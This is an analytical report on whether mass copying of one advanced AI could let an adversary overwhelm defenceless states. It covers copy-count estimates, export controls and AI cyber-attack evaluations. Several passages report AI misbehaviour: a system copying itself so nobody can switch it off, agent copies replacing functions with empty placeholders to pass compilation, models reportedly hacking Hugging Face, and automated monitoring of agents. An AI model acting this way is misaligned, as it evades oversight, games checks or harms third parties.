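# Defensive duplication risk: could mass copying of one advanced AI system leave other countries helpless?

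## What is the scenario?

An advanced AI system is stored as a very large computer file. Whoever has the file can run copies of it on many machines at once, each doing a different job. This is a large part of why AI systems are useful to businesses and laboratories. It also matters for national security, because one country in a conflict might have such a system while the other does not.

Suppose a state or a well-funded group obtains one of the most capable AI systems and runs a hundred thousand copies in its own data centres. Some look for flaws in the software that runs a neighbour's power grid, banks and ministries. Others design drones, sift intercepted messages or plan operations, day and night. The neighbour has good engineers, perhaps a few thousand, but no comparable system. In the time they take to repair one flaw, the copies find twenty more. The power grid fails before the government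 persuades an ally to lend it an equally capable system.

In this report, "defensive duplication risk" means the risk of losing any effective defence once someone else can copy a capable AI system at will. The "adversary" is the state or group that runs the copies and is willing to use them against others. The term is not established, and related research appears under other names, including decisive strategic advantage, model theft and the offence-defence balance (how easy attack is relative to defence with a given technology).

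In this scenario, people give the orders and the copies carry them out. An AI system could also copy itself against its operator's wishes, for instance by spreading copies across poorly secured computers so that nobody can switch it off. That is a separate threat, and Yoshua Bengio's 2024 paper for the Aspen Institute, *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, lists the two separately.

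### One file, many copies

To train a model, a program feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts the billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. The finished numbers, called weights, are what the file contains. Running the trained model is called inference. Both training and inference need compute, the computing power of specialised chips (often graphics processing units, or GPUs). A copy, or instance, is one running session of the model. All copies use the same weights and differ only in the task and material they are given.

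Frontier models are the most capable models at any given time. Some developers keep the weights of their models on guarded servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, and anyone with enough chips can run these open-weight models without asking the developer.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) describes AI as a form of capital with high fixed costs of development and low marginal costs of replication, so the developer spends heavily once and each further use adds little to the cost. Weapons are harder to copy. The hundredth fighter jet needs its own airframe and engines, and a spy who steals the blueprints still has to build a factory. Experts are harder still to copy, since the second surgeon takes as many years to train as the first. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) adds another difference. An employer who wants ten thousand engineers has to hire people of widely varying talent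 and diligence, whereas the owner of AI systems can test several, pick the one that performs best for its running cost, and copy only that one.

Stealing a model could also expose more secrets than an ordinary leak. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes a hypothetical model trained on a large body of classified information. Security services keep such information in separate compartments so that a single leak reveals only part of it, but a thief who copied the model would in effect have stolen everything in its training data.

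Running a copy is cheap only compared with training the model, because each copy occupies chips and uses electricity for as long as it works. The best-known estimates of the number of copies are therefore based on how many the training computers could run afterwards. Bengio writes that tens of thousands of GPUs used for training could then run the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated workers. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects the resources that train a powerful model to run millions of instances of it, each absorbing information and acting at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Both estimates assume that whoever runs the copies has a cluster of that size, but someone who stole the model file would have to find the chips elsewhere.

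### Four steps

For the neighbour in the opening example to end up helpless, four things have to happen:

1. The adversary obtains a highly capable system.
2. It runs the system at scale.
3. It turns the copies' work into power over others.
4. Those others find no counter in time.

Any of these steps can fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step in a chain like this needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole. A scenario can be unlikely even if every step sounds fairly likely. As an invented example, if each of the four steps had an even chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the full chain would have a one in sixteen chance. Nobody has measured the real odds.

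An adversary can obtain a system by building one, stealing the weights of someone else's, or downloading an open-weight model if a good enough one exists. It can also try distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's outputs to get an approximate copy of its abilities. But theft can fail, and an approximate copy may be weaker in the abilities that made the original most dangerous. Renting access to someone else's system is weaker than any of these routes, because the provider can cut it off. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts. The suspension would not have affected anyone who already had the weights on their own machines.

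The number of copies an adversary can run depends on its chips, power and money, and falling computing costs help it up to a point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, estimates that better hardware and more efficient software together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. On that trend, a budget that pays for a thousand copies of a model this year would pay for at least four thousand copies of the same model next year. But the defender's costs fall as well. The report also warns that more advanced systems might need much more compute, and that this may matter most in adversarial settings such as cyber defence, where cheaper AI encourages both attackers and defenders to use far more of it. An adversary with a great many copies of last year's model might still be outmatched by a defender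 using a newer one.

Turning work into power is harder to picture, because copies produce code, designs and plans, and a plan has no military effect until someone carries it out. The case most favourable to the adversary is that copies could make failed attempts affordable. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that research organisations developed when ten thousand attempts at a difficult scientific problem almost always cost too much. If copies make attempts cheap, it becomes sensible to try even when each attempt has only a tiny fraction of a good human team's chance of success. Advantage would then depend less on scarce experts and more on who has abundant compute and energy.

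But Amodei's 2024 essay lists things that more intelligence does not speed up, or not at first. Experiments and hardware take time, some questions lack data, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws, habits and governments slow things down further. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, for example, and more pilots are little help if there are no more planes for them to fly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies similar reasoning to weapons. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, so AI may not, at least in the short term, allow anyone to manufacture new arms fast enough to matter. These limits matter much less for cyber attacks, which use software to attack software, so a version of the scenario that relies on them needs fewer favourable assumptions than one that relies on manufacturing drones.

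The last step depends on the other countries. They may fix their weaknesses first, borrow a comparable system, or threaten retaliation by older means. They may also be closer behind than the scenario assumes. *Against racing to AGI* calls it plausible that very advanced AI would give a decisive advantage over rivals who have only current AI, but doubtful that it would do so over rivals whose systems are slightly behind. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if capability rises gradually, other states can run their own projects and keep rough military parity. It adds that a military advantage over a nuclear power would be decisive only if it undermined that power's ability to threaten retaliation.

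That final condition protects fewer countries than it may seem to. Most states have neither nuclear weapons nor a frontier model. A middle power, meaning a country with some weight in world affairs that does not build frontier models, may also lack nuclear weapons. It would then depend on allies or on defences bought abroad for much of its counter. The scenario can therefore fail against the United States or China and still hold against many other countries.

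### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called the end state a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton need not be a tyranny, since a democratic world republic would count. Bostrom thought one could arise if a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology gave one agency a decisive lead, which it could then use to stop others from catching up. The note does not discuss running many copies of a machine.

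His 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied the other term, decisive strategic advantage, for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Later writers keep the core idea of a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and to stay in that position. Within months, readers were arguing over the term in an online reading group (KatjaGrace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). One participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its atomic monopoly in 1945 if it had used the weapon without restraint. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that a few ruined cities would not have crippled it.

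The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the most useful reply in that group. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised the world. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He noted that a project with a billion-dollar budget that became ten thousand times more productive would still command only a modest fraction of world output, and that a firm that grew rich this way was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to conquer anybody. The point about confiscation applies more to companies than to states, which have their own armies. The dependence on speed and surprise applies to both, and has remained central to the dispute.

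Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) introduced the argument that human-level AI systems would be dangerous if there were enough of them. Most earlier treatments had imagined a machine far cleverer than any human. Karnofsky estimated that the compute used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. However, he was writing about AI that turns on humanity of its own accord. He considers the objection that a balance of power will hold because many companies and governments will have AI. He calls this a reasonable response to many horror stories about military technology, but says it fails in his scenario because the AIs side with one another against people. That answer doesn't apply when a human adversary commands the copies and other states command copies of their own, so the objection still stands in that case.

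In 2024 several writers shifted the focus to states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that a lead of only months could be decisive if progress became fast enough, even against nuclear deterrents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses his essays to illustrate one of the main schools of thought about where AI leads. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the same prospect from the perspective of foreign governments. It argues that they might fear that the country with powerful AI would use its advantage to undermine their survival, a possibility it calls "trampling", and that they could act on this fear whether or not the advantage was real.

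Bengio's paper of the same year is more guarded. Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, thinks the hundreds of thousands of automated workers would matter first of all in AI research, where they could speed up the development of systems well beyond human level. Malicious use could then gradually lead to economic, political or military dominance, "if no counter-acting power is in place". The lack of such a power is the fourth step of the chain, and he thinks governments can still influence it through control over the most advanced models, treaties that states can verify, and a network of publicly governed laboratories in different countries. He also warns that racing to build more advanced AI before one's adversaries could worsen the other dangers.

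The most quoted image of the scenario is Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which *Machines of Loving Grace* uses to describe millions of AI copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. That essay is mostly about what the copies might do for medicine and poverty, but by January 2026 he was using the same image as a warning. According to Fortune (2026), his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* says such a country may be the most serious national security threat in a century and could materialise within one to two years. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, treats AI as likely to be the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation. It imagines a virtual population of 100 million and assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. Amodei suggests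 that a nation without powerful AI, or even one three years behind, might face this population as medieval swordsmen would face Marines of the Second World War.

The passage is vivid, but it is an analogy and gives no estimate of how likely such a mismatch is. It introduces a case for a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Amodei has inside knowledge of these systems and also sells them, so readers have reason to take his view seriously and to treat it with caution. Ten million copies working on drone manufacture would still need motors, batteries and factories, which is the problem of pilots without planes that he raised in his own 2024 essay.

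## How many copies could one actor run?

The AI chips that manufacturers ship between 2025 and 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of copies of the most capable models of October 2026. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, base this estimate on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. This memory is in short supply, so the shipments indicate how many chips the industry can build. Li and Bye convert the shipments into a number of Nvidia GB300 chips and multiply by the number of copies that one GB300 can serve at once. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gives the range as 33 million to 171 million copies in *Economic impact of AI*.

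A copy can work nights and weekends, so it can work about four times as many hours a week as a full-time employee. Li and Bye therefore estimate that the copies together could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million people. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that needs much less computing power.

This estimate covers all the world's new hardware, which no single actor owns. Some of the chips will train models instead of running them, and others will sit unused until data centres are finished. An actor with a tenth of the hardware could run 3 million to 17 million copies of a frontier model, and an actor with a thousandth of it could run 33,000 to 171,000.

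### The formula

Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. The number of copies that a fleet of chips can run depends on two rates:

**copies = tokens per second from the whole fleet ÷ tokens per second that one copy needs**

The best-documented inputs are for OpenAI in autumn 2025. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that the part of OpenAI's chip fleet that ran models had performance equal to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They estimated that part's output in two ways.

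Epoch AI's hardware estimate starts from the roughly 10²⁵ arithmetic operations that such a fleet can perform in a day, after allowing for the large part of each chip's capacity that goes unused. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, so the fleet could produce between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. The usage estimate starts from about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at 4,000 tokens each. Adding the use by businesses that connect their own software to the model brings this to about 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combines the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million a second. Google reported a similar volume for its own models, about 35 trillion a day.

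It is harder to estimate how many tokens a second one copy needs. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second, but a model may need many more tokens to do the same work. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided, has collected software tasks to test them on. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on each task that takes a person an hour. A copy would have to use 28 to 278 tokens a second to keep pace with the person.

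The table applies these rates to OpenAI's fleet and to a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that the small cluster matches OpenAI's output per chip, about 458 tokens a second.

| | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 480,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the fleet, tokens per second | 458,000 | 220 million |
| Copies at 8 tokens per second | 55,000 | 26 million |
| Copies at 28 tokens per second | 16,500 | 7.9 million |
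| Copies at 278 tokens per second | 1,650 | 790,000 |

A less experienced operator would probably do worse than OpenAI, because serving a large model efficiently takes skilled engineering and a steady stream of requests that the chips can process together. But even at half the efficiency, the small cluster could still run more than 800 copies under the bottom row's assumptions, each working at a person's pace around the clock.

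A thousand-chip cluster is small enough to run without a national effort. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, which together needed over 10 gigawatts of power. That is roughly 0.7 kilowatts each, so a thousand would draw about 0.7 megawatts. The hundred thousand copies in the previous section's opening example would need about 6,000 chips if each ran at 28 tokens a second, or 61,000 at 278. A cluster of 61,000 chips would fill a big commercial data centre and draw about 40 megawatts, which is well within the means of a large company and of most governments.

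Renting leads to a similar cost estimate. Epoch AI estimates that an hour's worth of a software engineer's debugging would cost $1 to $10 at GPT-5's price of about $10 per million tokens, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. Ten thousand hours' worth of this work would cost at most $100,000 with GPT-5.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Denain and colleagues count "digital workers", each of whom does one person's eight-hour day, so a copy that runs around the clock counts as three. Their median estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. (The post's one-line abstract gives "tens of millions" instead.) Most of that width comes from uncertainty about how many tokens a day's work takes. At the speed of human thought, a working day takes 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI's fleet amounts to 80 million workers. On the METR tasks, a day takes 800,000 to 8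 million tokens, which reduces the same fleet to between 24 million and 2.4 million workers.

Older estimates are based on how many copies of a model could run on the compute used to train it. Karnofsky's estimate is several hundred million copies for a year, while Tom Davidson, a researcher who models how fast AI might advance, gives a figure of 300,000 copies of GPT-4. The estimates differ a thousandfold largely because Karnofsky had in mind a human-level system that nobody had built, and he expected its training to take an enormous amount of compute. GPT-4 already existed but could not do most of a person's job.

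Other writers divide the available compute by the computing power of a human brain. Epoch AI finds that if a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common guess, OpenAI's 2025 compute would be equivalent to only about 100,000 workers, one-seventieth of Epoch AI's own median estimate.

The number of copies also depends on how fast each one runs. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will run about a million superintelligent copies at the end of 2027 on 6% of its compute. Each would think at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. The same total output could instead come from 50 million copies at human speed. Fifty slow copies can search fifty networks at once but cannot finish one long proof fifty times sooner, so an owner would choose according to the job. The forecast depends on large efficiency gains and specialised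 chips that might not arrive on time.

Token counts can greatly overstate how much work an AI system does. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao went from 63 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 to 180 trillion in June 2026, according to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*. At 240,000 tokens per working day, the June figure would equal 750 million workers, roughly as many people as have jobs in China, and nobody thinks Doubao does that much work. Agents repeatedly reread their instructions and earlier steps, and each rereading adds to the count. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, more than 85% of agents' tokens come from text that the system has already stored.

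Stored text takes little computation to process but takes up memory, so a chip with more and faster memory can serve many more agents than its raw speed suggests. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the total capacity of AI chips to run agents, counting all those sold, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. According to the Russian technology site ixbt, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one GB300 in Li's model serves eight times as many agent requests as an H200, a slightly older Nvidia chip, though its advantage in raw speed is much smaller. But when Epoch AI checked the model against a real system, the Chinese Kimi K3, the GB300 produced only about half the predicted output. Counting an adversary's chips in H100-equivalents therefore gives only a rough idea of how many copies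 it could run, and a fleet of older chips would probably run fewer than the count implies.

None of these figures properly accounts for failure. The philosopher Toby Ord found in 2025 that AI agents' success rate falls roughly exponentially with the length of a task. An agent with an even chance of finishing a one-hour task has about a one in four chance at two hours and one in sixteen at four. Sixteen copies attempting a four-hour task will therefore produce one success on average, so the useful fleet is a sixteenth of its nominal size, provided the owner can tell success from failure. Otherwise, people have to sort the right answer from about fifteen wrong ones.

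The largest qualification is that Denain and colleagues counted workers only for tasks that models could already do. On any other task the number of useful copies was zero, however many chips OpenAI had. Models have improved a great deal since then and can do a wider range of tasks, but every estimate here still applies only to tasks that models can do.

### If each task needs more thinking

Ord has also given a reason why all these numbers could be lower. Developers increasingly get better results by letting a model work longer on each task, which uses more inference. If a new ability takes 100 times more inference per task, the same chips support 1% as many useful copies. In the table's bottom two rows, the small cluster would support 16 to 165 copies instead of 1,650 to 16,500, and OpenAI's 2025 fleet would support 7,900 to 79,000.

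Estimates of the number of copies, such as Karnofsky's, depend on training taking vastly more compute than running. If a system reaches human level mainly by thinking for a long time, its owner may at first have enough chips to run only a few copies. A thief with far fewer chips could run even fewer.

Prices have been falling fast enough to weaken this limit. According to Epoch AI, the cost of a given level of performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, an actor could run 100 times as much inference for the same money after 22 months. At the slower rate that Genewein and colleagues give for a fixed workload, at least fourfold a year, this would take up to three years and four months.

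Neither rate applies directly to an adversary with one stolen model. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* explains that the headline comparison tracks the cost of answering a question in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, with any model that scores at least 81.25%. Part of the fall therefore comes from newer, cheaper models replacing older ones, whereas a stolen model stays the same size. Its holder could still buy better chips, improve the software that runs it, or distil it into a smaller model, but each of these takes money and expertise. Costs may also fall more slowly for planning an operation over several days than for answering a short science question.

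Ord's argument is therefore strongest in the first months after a new ability appears, and it weakens over time. An adversary could run a few copies of the newest system at full strength, or many copies of a system that is a year or two old.

### Who has the chips

More than 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and that share is growing, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). That would be over 10 million of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026.

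Within the United States, many AI chips are outside the few best-known laboratories. Denain and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's whole fleet, including chips used for training, came to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute that year, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest was outside the leading laboratories, though their share may grow substantially within a few years. A government that could direct all the chips on its soil could therefore run far more copies than any laboratory does, but it would have to take those chips from other work. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to a May 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so copies that plan military operations would displace copies that paying customers want.

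China and every other country share the rest, roughly 4.5 million H100-equivalents at most on the same figures. At the efficiency assumed in the table, a fleet of 1 million H100-equivalents could run between 1.65 million and 16.5 million copies if it did nothing else.

The American share and the world total come from different dates and may differ in whether they count chips by owner or by location, so the remainder could be very inaccurate. American cloud companies also own some of the chips in other countries.

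All these stocks are growing. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that bought no new chips for two years would lose about nine-tenths of its share of the world's compute, even if all its existing machines still worked.

### What export controls can change

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. These controls reduce the output of an adversary's fleet, which is the numerator of the formula. The supply of parts is a good place to apply them. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90% by value of both the world's high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. All four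 companies are American. Agents depend heavily on memory, so a country cut off from the best memory loses more copies than its raw computing speed would suggest.

China can partly make up for chip export controls by producing its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to improve its AI hardware substantially by 2030, but the controls limit the methods that would help it most. Some American legislators want tighter controls. In the summer of 2026, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported that three bills on chip exports to China were set to go into the Senate's annual defence bill.

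Controls on sales also leave a gap, because a company can rent chips that it is barred from buying. In *AI #189*, the blogger thezvi objects to Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, leasing 100,000 such chips. Rented chips are easier to take back than sold ones, since the owner can end the lease, but they run copies just as well during the lease.

Controls also don't directly change the denominator of the formula, the hardware each copy needs. On Li and Bye's figures, the same hardware runs 11 to 58 times as many copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro as of a top model. If DeepSeek V4 Pro were good enough for an adversary's purposes, switching to it from a top model would more than offset a control that cut the adversary's chips by 90%. Efficiency gains could also offset controls. If they let the adversary run four times as many copies per chip each year, six months of gains would make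 up for losing half its chips. Its rivals would be gaining at the same rate, though, so the controls would still have halved its number of copies relative to theirs.

If two countries both have strong systems, their relative numbers of copies matter most. The United States has more than twice the compute of all other countries together, and controls help to keep that lead. For a country with no comparable system, the adversary's absolute number matters more, and controls can do much less to limit it. Controls would have to remove more than 99% of the chips from an owner of 1 million H100-equivalents to keep it below ten thousand copies, even with each copy running at 278 tokens a second. Ord's hundredfold increase in inference would still leave that owner with at least 16,500 copies. So many copies might not achieve much more than a few hundred would, because some work is hard to divide.

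## What can thousands of copies do that one cannot?

Extra copies can do many separate tasks at once, all try the same task until one succeeds, or divide up a large project. The benefit of adding copies grows at a different rate in each case, so an adversary with a hundred thousand copies may be a thousand times stronger at some jobs than one with a hundred, but hardly stronger at others.

The simplest advantage of having many copies is that they can work on separate tasks at the same time. If one copy can search a program for flaws in a day, a thousand copies can search a thousand programs in a day. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents (copies that use software tools and work through many steps on their own) were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

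People can't read the output of 30,000 agents, so Anthropic leaves most of the supervision to other software. An automated monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in all. Another system selects roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of those. This monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour, and judging whether a design or an analysis is good usually takes more effort. An adversary could skip the checks, but it would then discover its copies' mistakes later.

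### Many attempts at one task

Suppose one copy has a probability p of succeeding at a task, and k copies try it independently. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

If each copy has a 30% chance of success (p = 0.3), ten copies have a 97% chance of at least one success. Large numbers can help even when the odds are very poor. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and five thousand have a 99% chance.

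The formula holds only if the attempts are independent. If all ten copies fail for the same reason, the chance of success stays at 30%, however many copies the owner adds. An average success rate of 30% could mean that the model has a 30% chance at every task of a certain kind, or that it always succeeds at three tasks in ten and never at the other seven. Real models probably fall somewhere in between. For example, a model might average 30% by succeeding 60% of the time at half the tasks and never at the rest. Ten copies would then solve almost every task in the first half and none in the second, for a total of about 50%, and even a million copies would not exceed that.

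Identical copies tend to share blind spots because they have the same weights, and so the same gaps in knowledge and the same habits, whereas human engineers have had different educations. The copies' behavior still varies, because the software that runs a model usually picks each token partly at random, and a small early difference can lead two copies to take different approaches. The owner can add variety by giving them different instructions or material. Variety helps when the model is able to find the answer but often misses it. It helps much less when the model lacks the knowledge or skill to find the answer, or when every copy would rate a wrong answer as correct.

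Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, illustrate both situations. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports how Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, performed in attacks on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

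The model completed the attack in three of ten runs on the same network, so it could sometimes overcome the network's difficulties. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, ten copies would have a 97% chance of completing at least one attack. But the same version could not finish AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts, and more copies might have got stuck there too.

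AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. AISI gave both versions the same number of attempts, so the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" came from a better model. Epoch AI explains that the earlier results came from an internal version close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the later version was much stronger. If someone had stolen the earlier version's weights, every copy would have had the same weaknesses unless the thief could train it further.

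Ten runs are also a small sample, and three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, ten independent attempts would have only about an even chance of producing at least one success.

The networks were small and undefended. AISI gave the model access to them at the start and did not penalize it for actions that would set off alarms. These conditions matter particularly for repeated attempts, because on a real network one clumsy failure could alert the defenders and make the next copy's job harder. AISI says it cannot tell from these tests whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

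An owner with a fixed number of chips also has to choose between more attempts and longer ones. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving near that limit. Ten short runs might therefore achieve less than one long run that uses the same total number of tokens.

### Sharing out a large project

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the most that a project can gain from being divided. Let s be the share of the work that must happen in sequence and n the number of copies. Then:

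**speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)**

If 10% of the work must happen in sequence, that part takes as long with a thousand copies as with one. Even if the other 90% took no time, the project could go only ten times faster.

| Share of work in sequence | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times faster | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
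| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

In the middle row, the last 900 copies raise the speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9. The owner could instead split the thousand copies into a hundred teams of ten, each with its own project. Each project would take nearly twice as long as it would with all thousand copies, but the owner would finish a hundred of them. That suits an adversary with many separate targets better than one racing to finish a single weapon.

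The law also overstates the gain from adding copies, because it leaves out the time they lose in coordinating. A software project of May 2026 shows some of these losses. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of a pre-release Claude model translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files, and the copies translated it in 11 days, using about 50 automated workflows. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs its creator, Jarred Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product.

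At the peak, four of the workflows ran at once, each with 16 copies, so about 64 copies were working. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and two others looked for mistakes. These reviewers saw only the finished change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. Another copy then made the corrections.

About two minutes into the first full run, copies began to interfere with one another's unfinished work. Giving every copy its own working folder would have filled the disk, so Sumner made four folders and banned the commands that caused the interference. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation then took about two days, but none of the code worked yet. Once the copies had sorted out how the parts depended on one another, about 16,000 errors remained. The copies divided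 these up by component, then turned to the failing tests. Most of the 11 days were therefore spent making the pieces work together.

Bun estimates the cost at around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, so the copies cut the calendar time roughly 33-fold compared with people. But nobody translated Bun with a single copy, so the project doesn't show how much 64 copies gained over one, let alone what 64,000 would gain.

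The work was also unusually easy to divide and check. The original program defined what every part should do, and on one Linux system the existing tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. A new weapon or an unfamiliar scientific problem has no comparable reference for checking the work. Sumner still had to spend most of the 11 days monitoring the workflows and changing their instructions when something went wrong.

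Some of the mistakes look like shared blind spots. When the instructions called for code that would compile (turn into a program that can run), copies began replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. One change to the instructions stopped this within hours, an advantage of identical copies, since one correction can reach them all. But 19 known faults got through the reviews and tests into the new version, and the team fixed them afterwards. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Reviewers built on another model might have caught more of them, or might have missed the same ones, since human programmers make such mistakes too.

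The finished program runs outside the company's tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, uses Bun, and the programmer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his installed copy of the tool.

AI systems have also done harm outside their developers' networks. In early September 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

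### From more code to more finished software

Bun's owners had one project and knew what would count as finishing it. Across the software industry, much of the extra code AI produces doesn't lead to extra products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, using records of when they used AI tools. It compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers and tracked how their activity changed.

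Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Agents that work in conversation with a programmer brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. However, the 180% increase in commits came with increases of only 50% in projects and 30% in releases. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

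Their explanation is that production moves at the pace of its slowest step, which is often a person who has to decide what to build, check it or get it approved. How easily AI effort can replace human effort is measured by the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. At zero, extra AI effort would be useless without extra human effort to match. In economists' standard formula, if both kinds of effort counted equally and human effort stayed fixed, an elasticity of 0.25 would mean that unlimited AI effort raised output by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption made for illustration.

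The study measures developers and their tools, and does not test what a fleet of copies under one owner could do. A state could reorganise its work around the copies, or accept less checking than any software company would. It could also have aims that don't depend on customers, so flat app use is weak evidence about whether a hostile agency could use a thousand new hacking tools.

### Did Anthropic's agents speed up its research?

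Anthropic comes closer to the scenario, since one organisation directs all 30,000 agents. It says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully on its own in any area the company measured.

Estimates of how much this sped up research are disputed and have changed within months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

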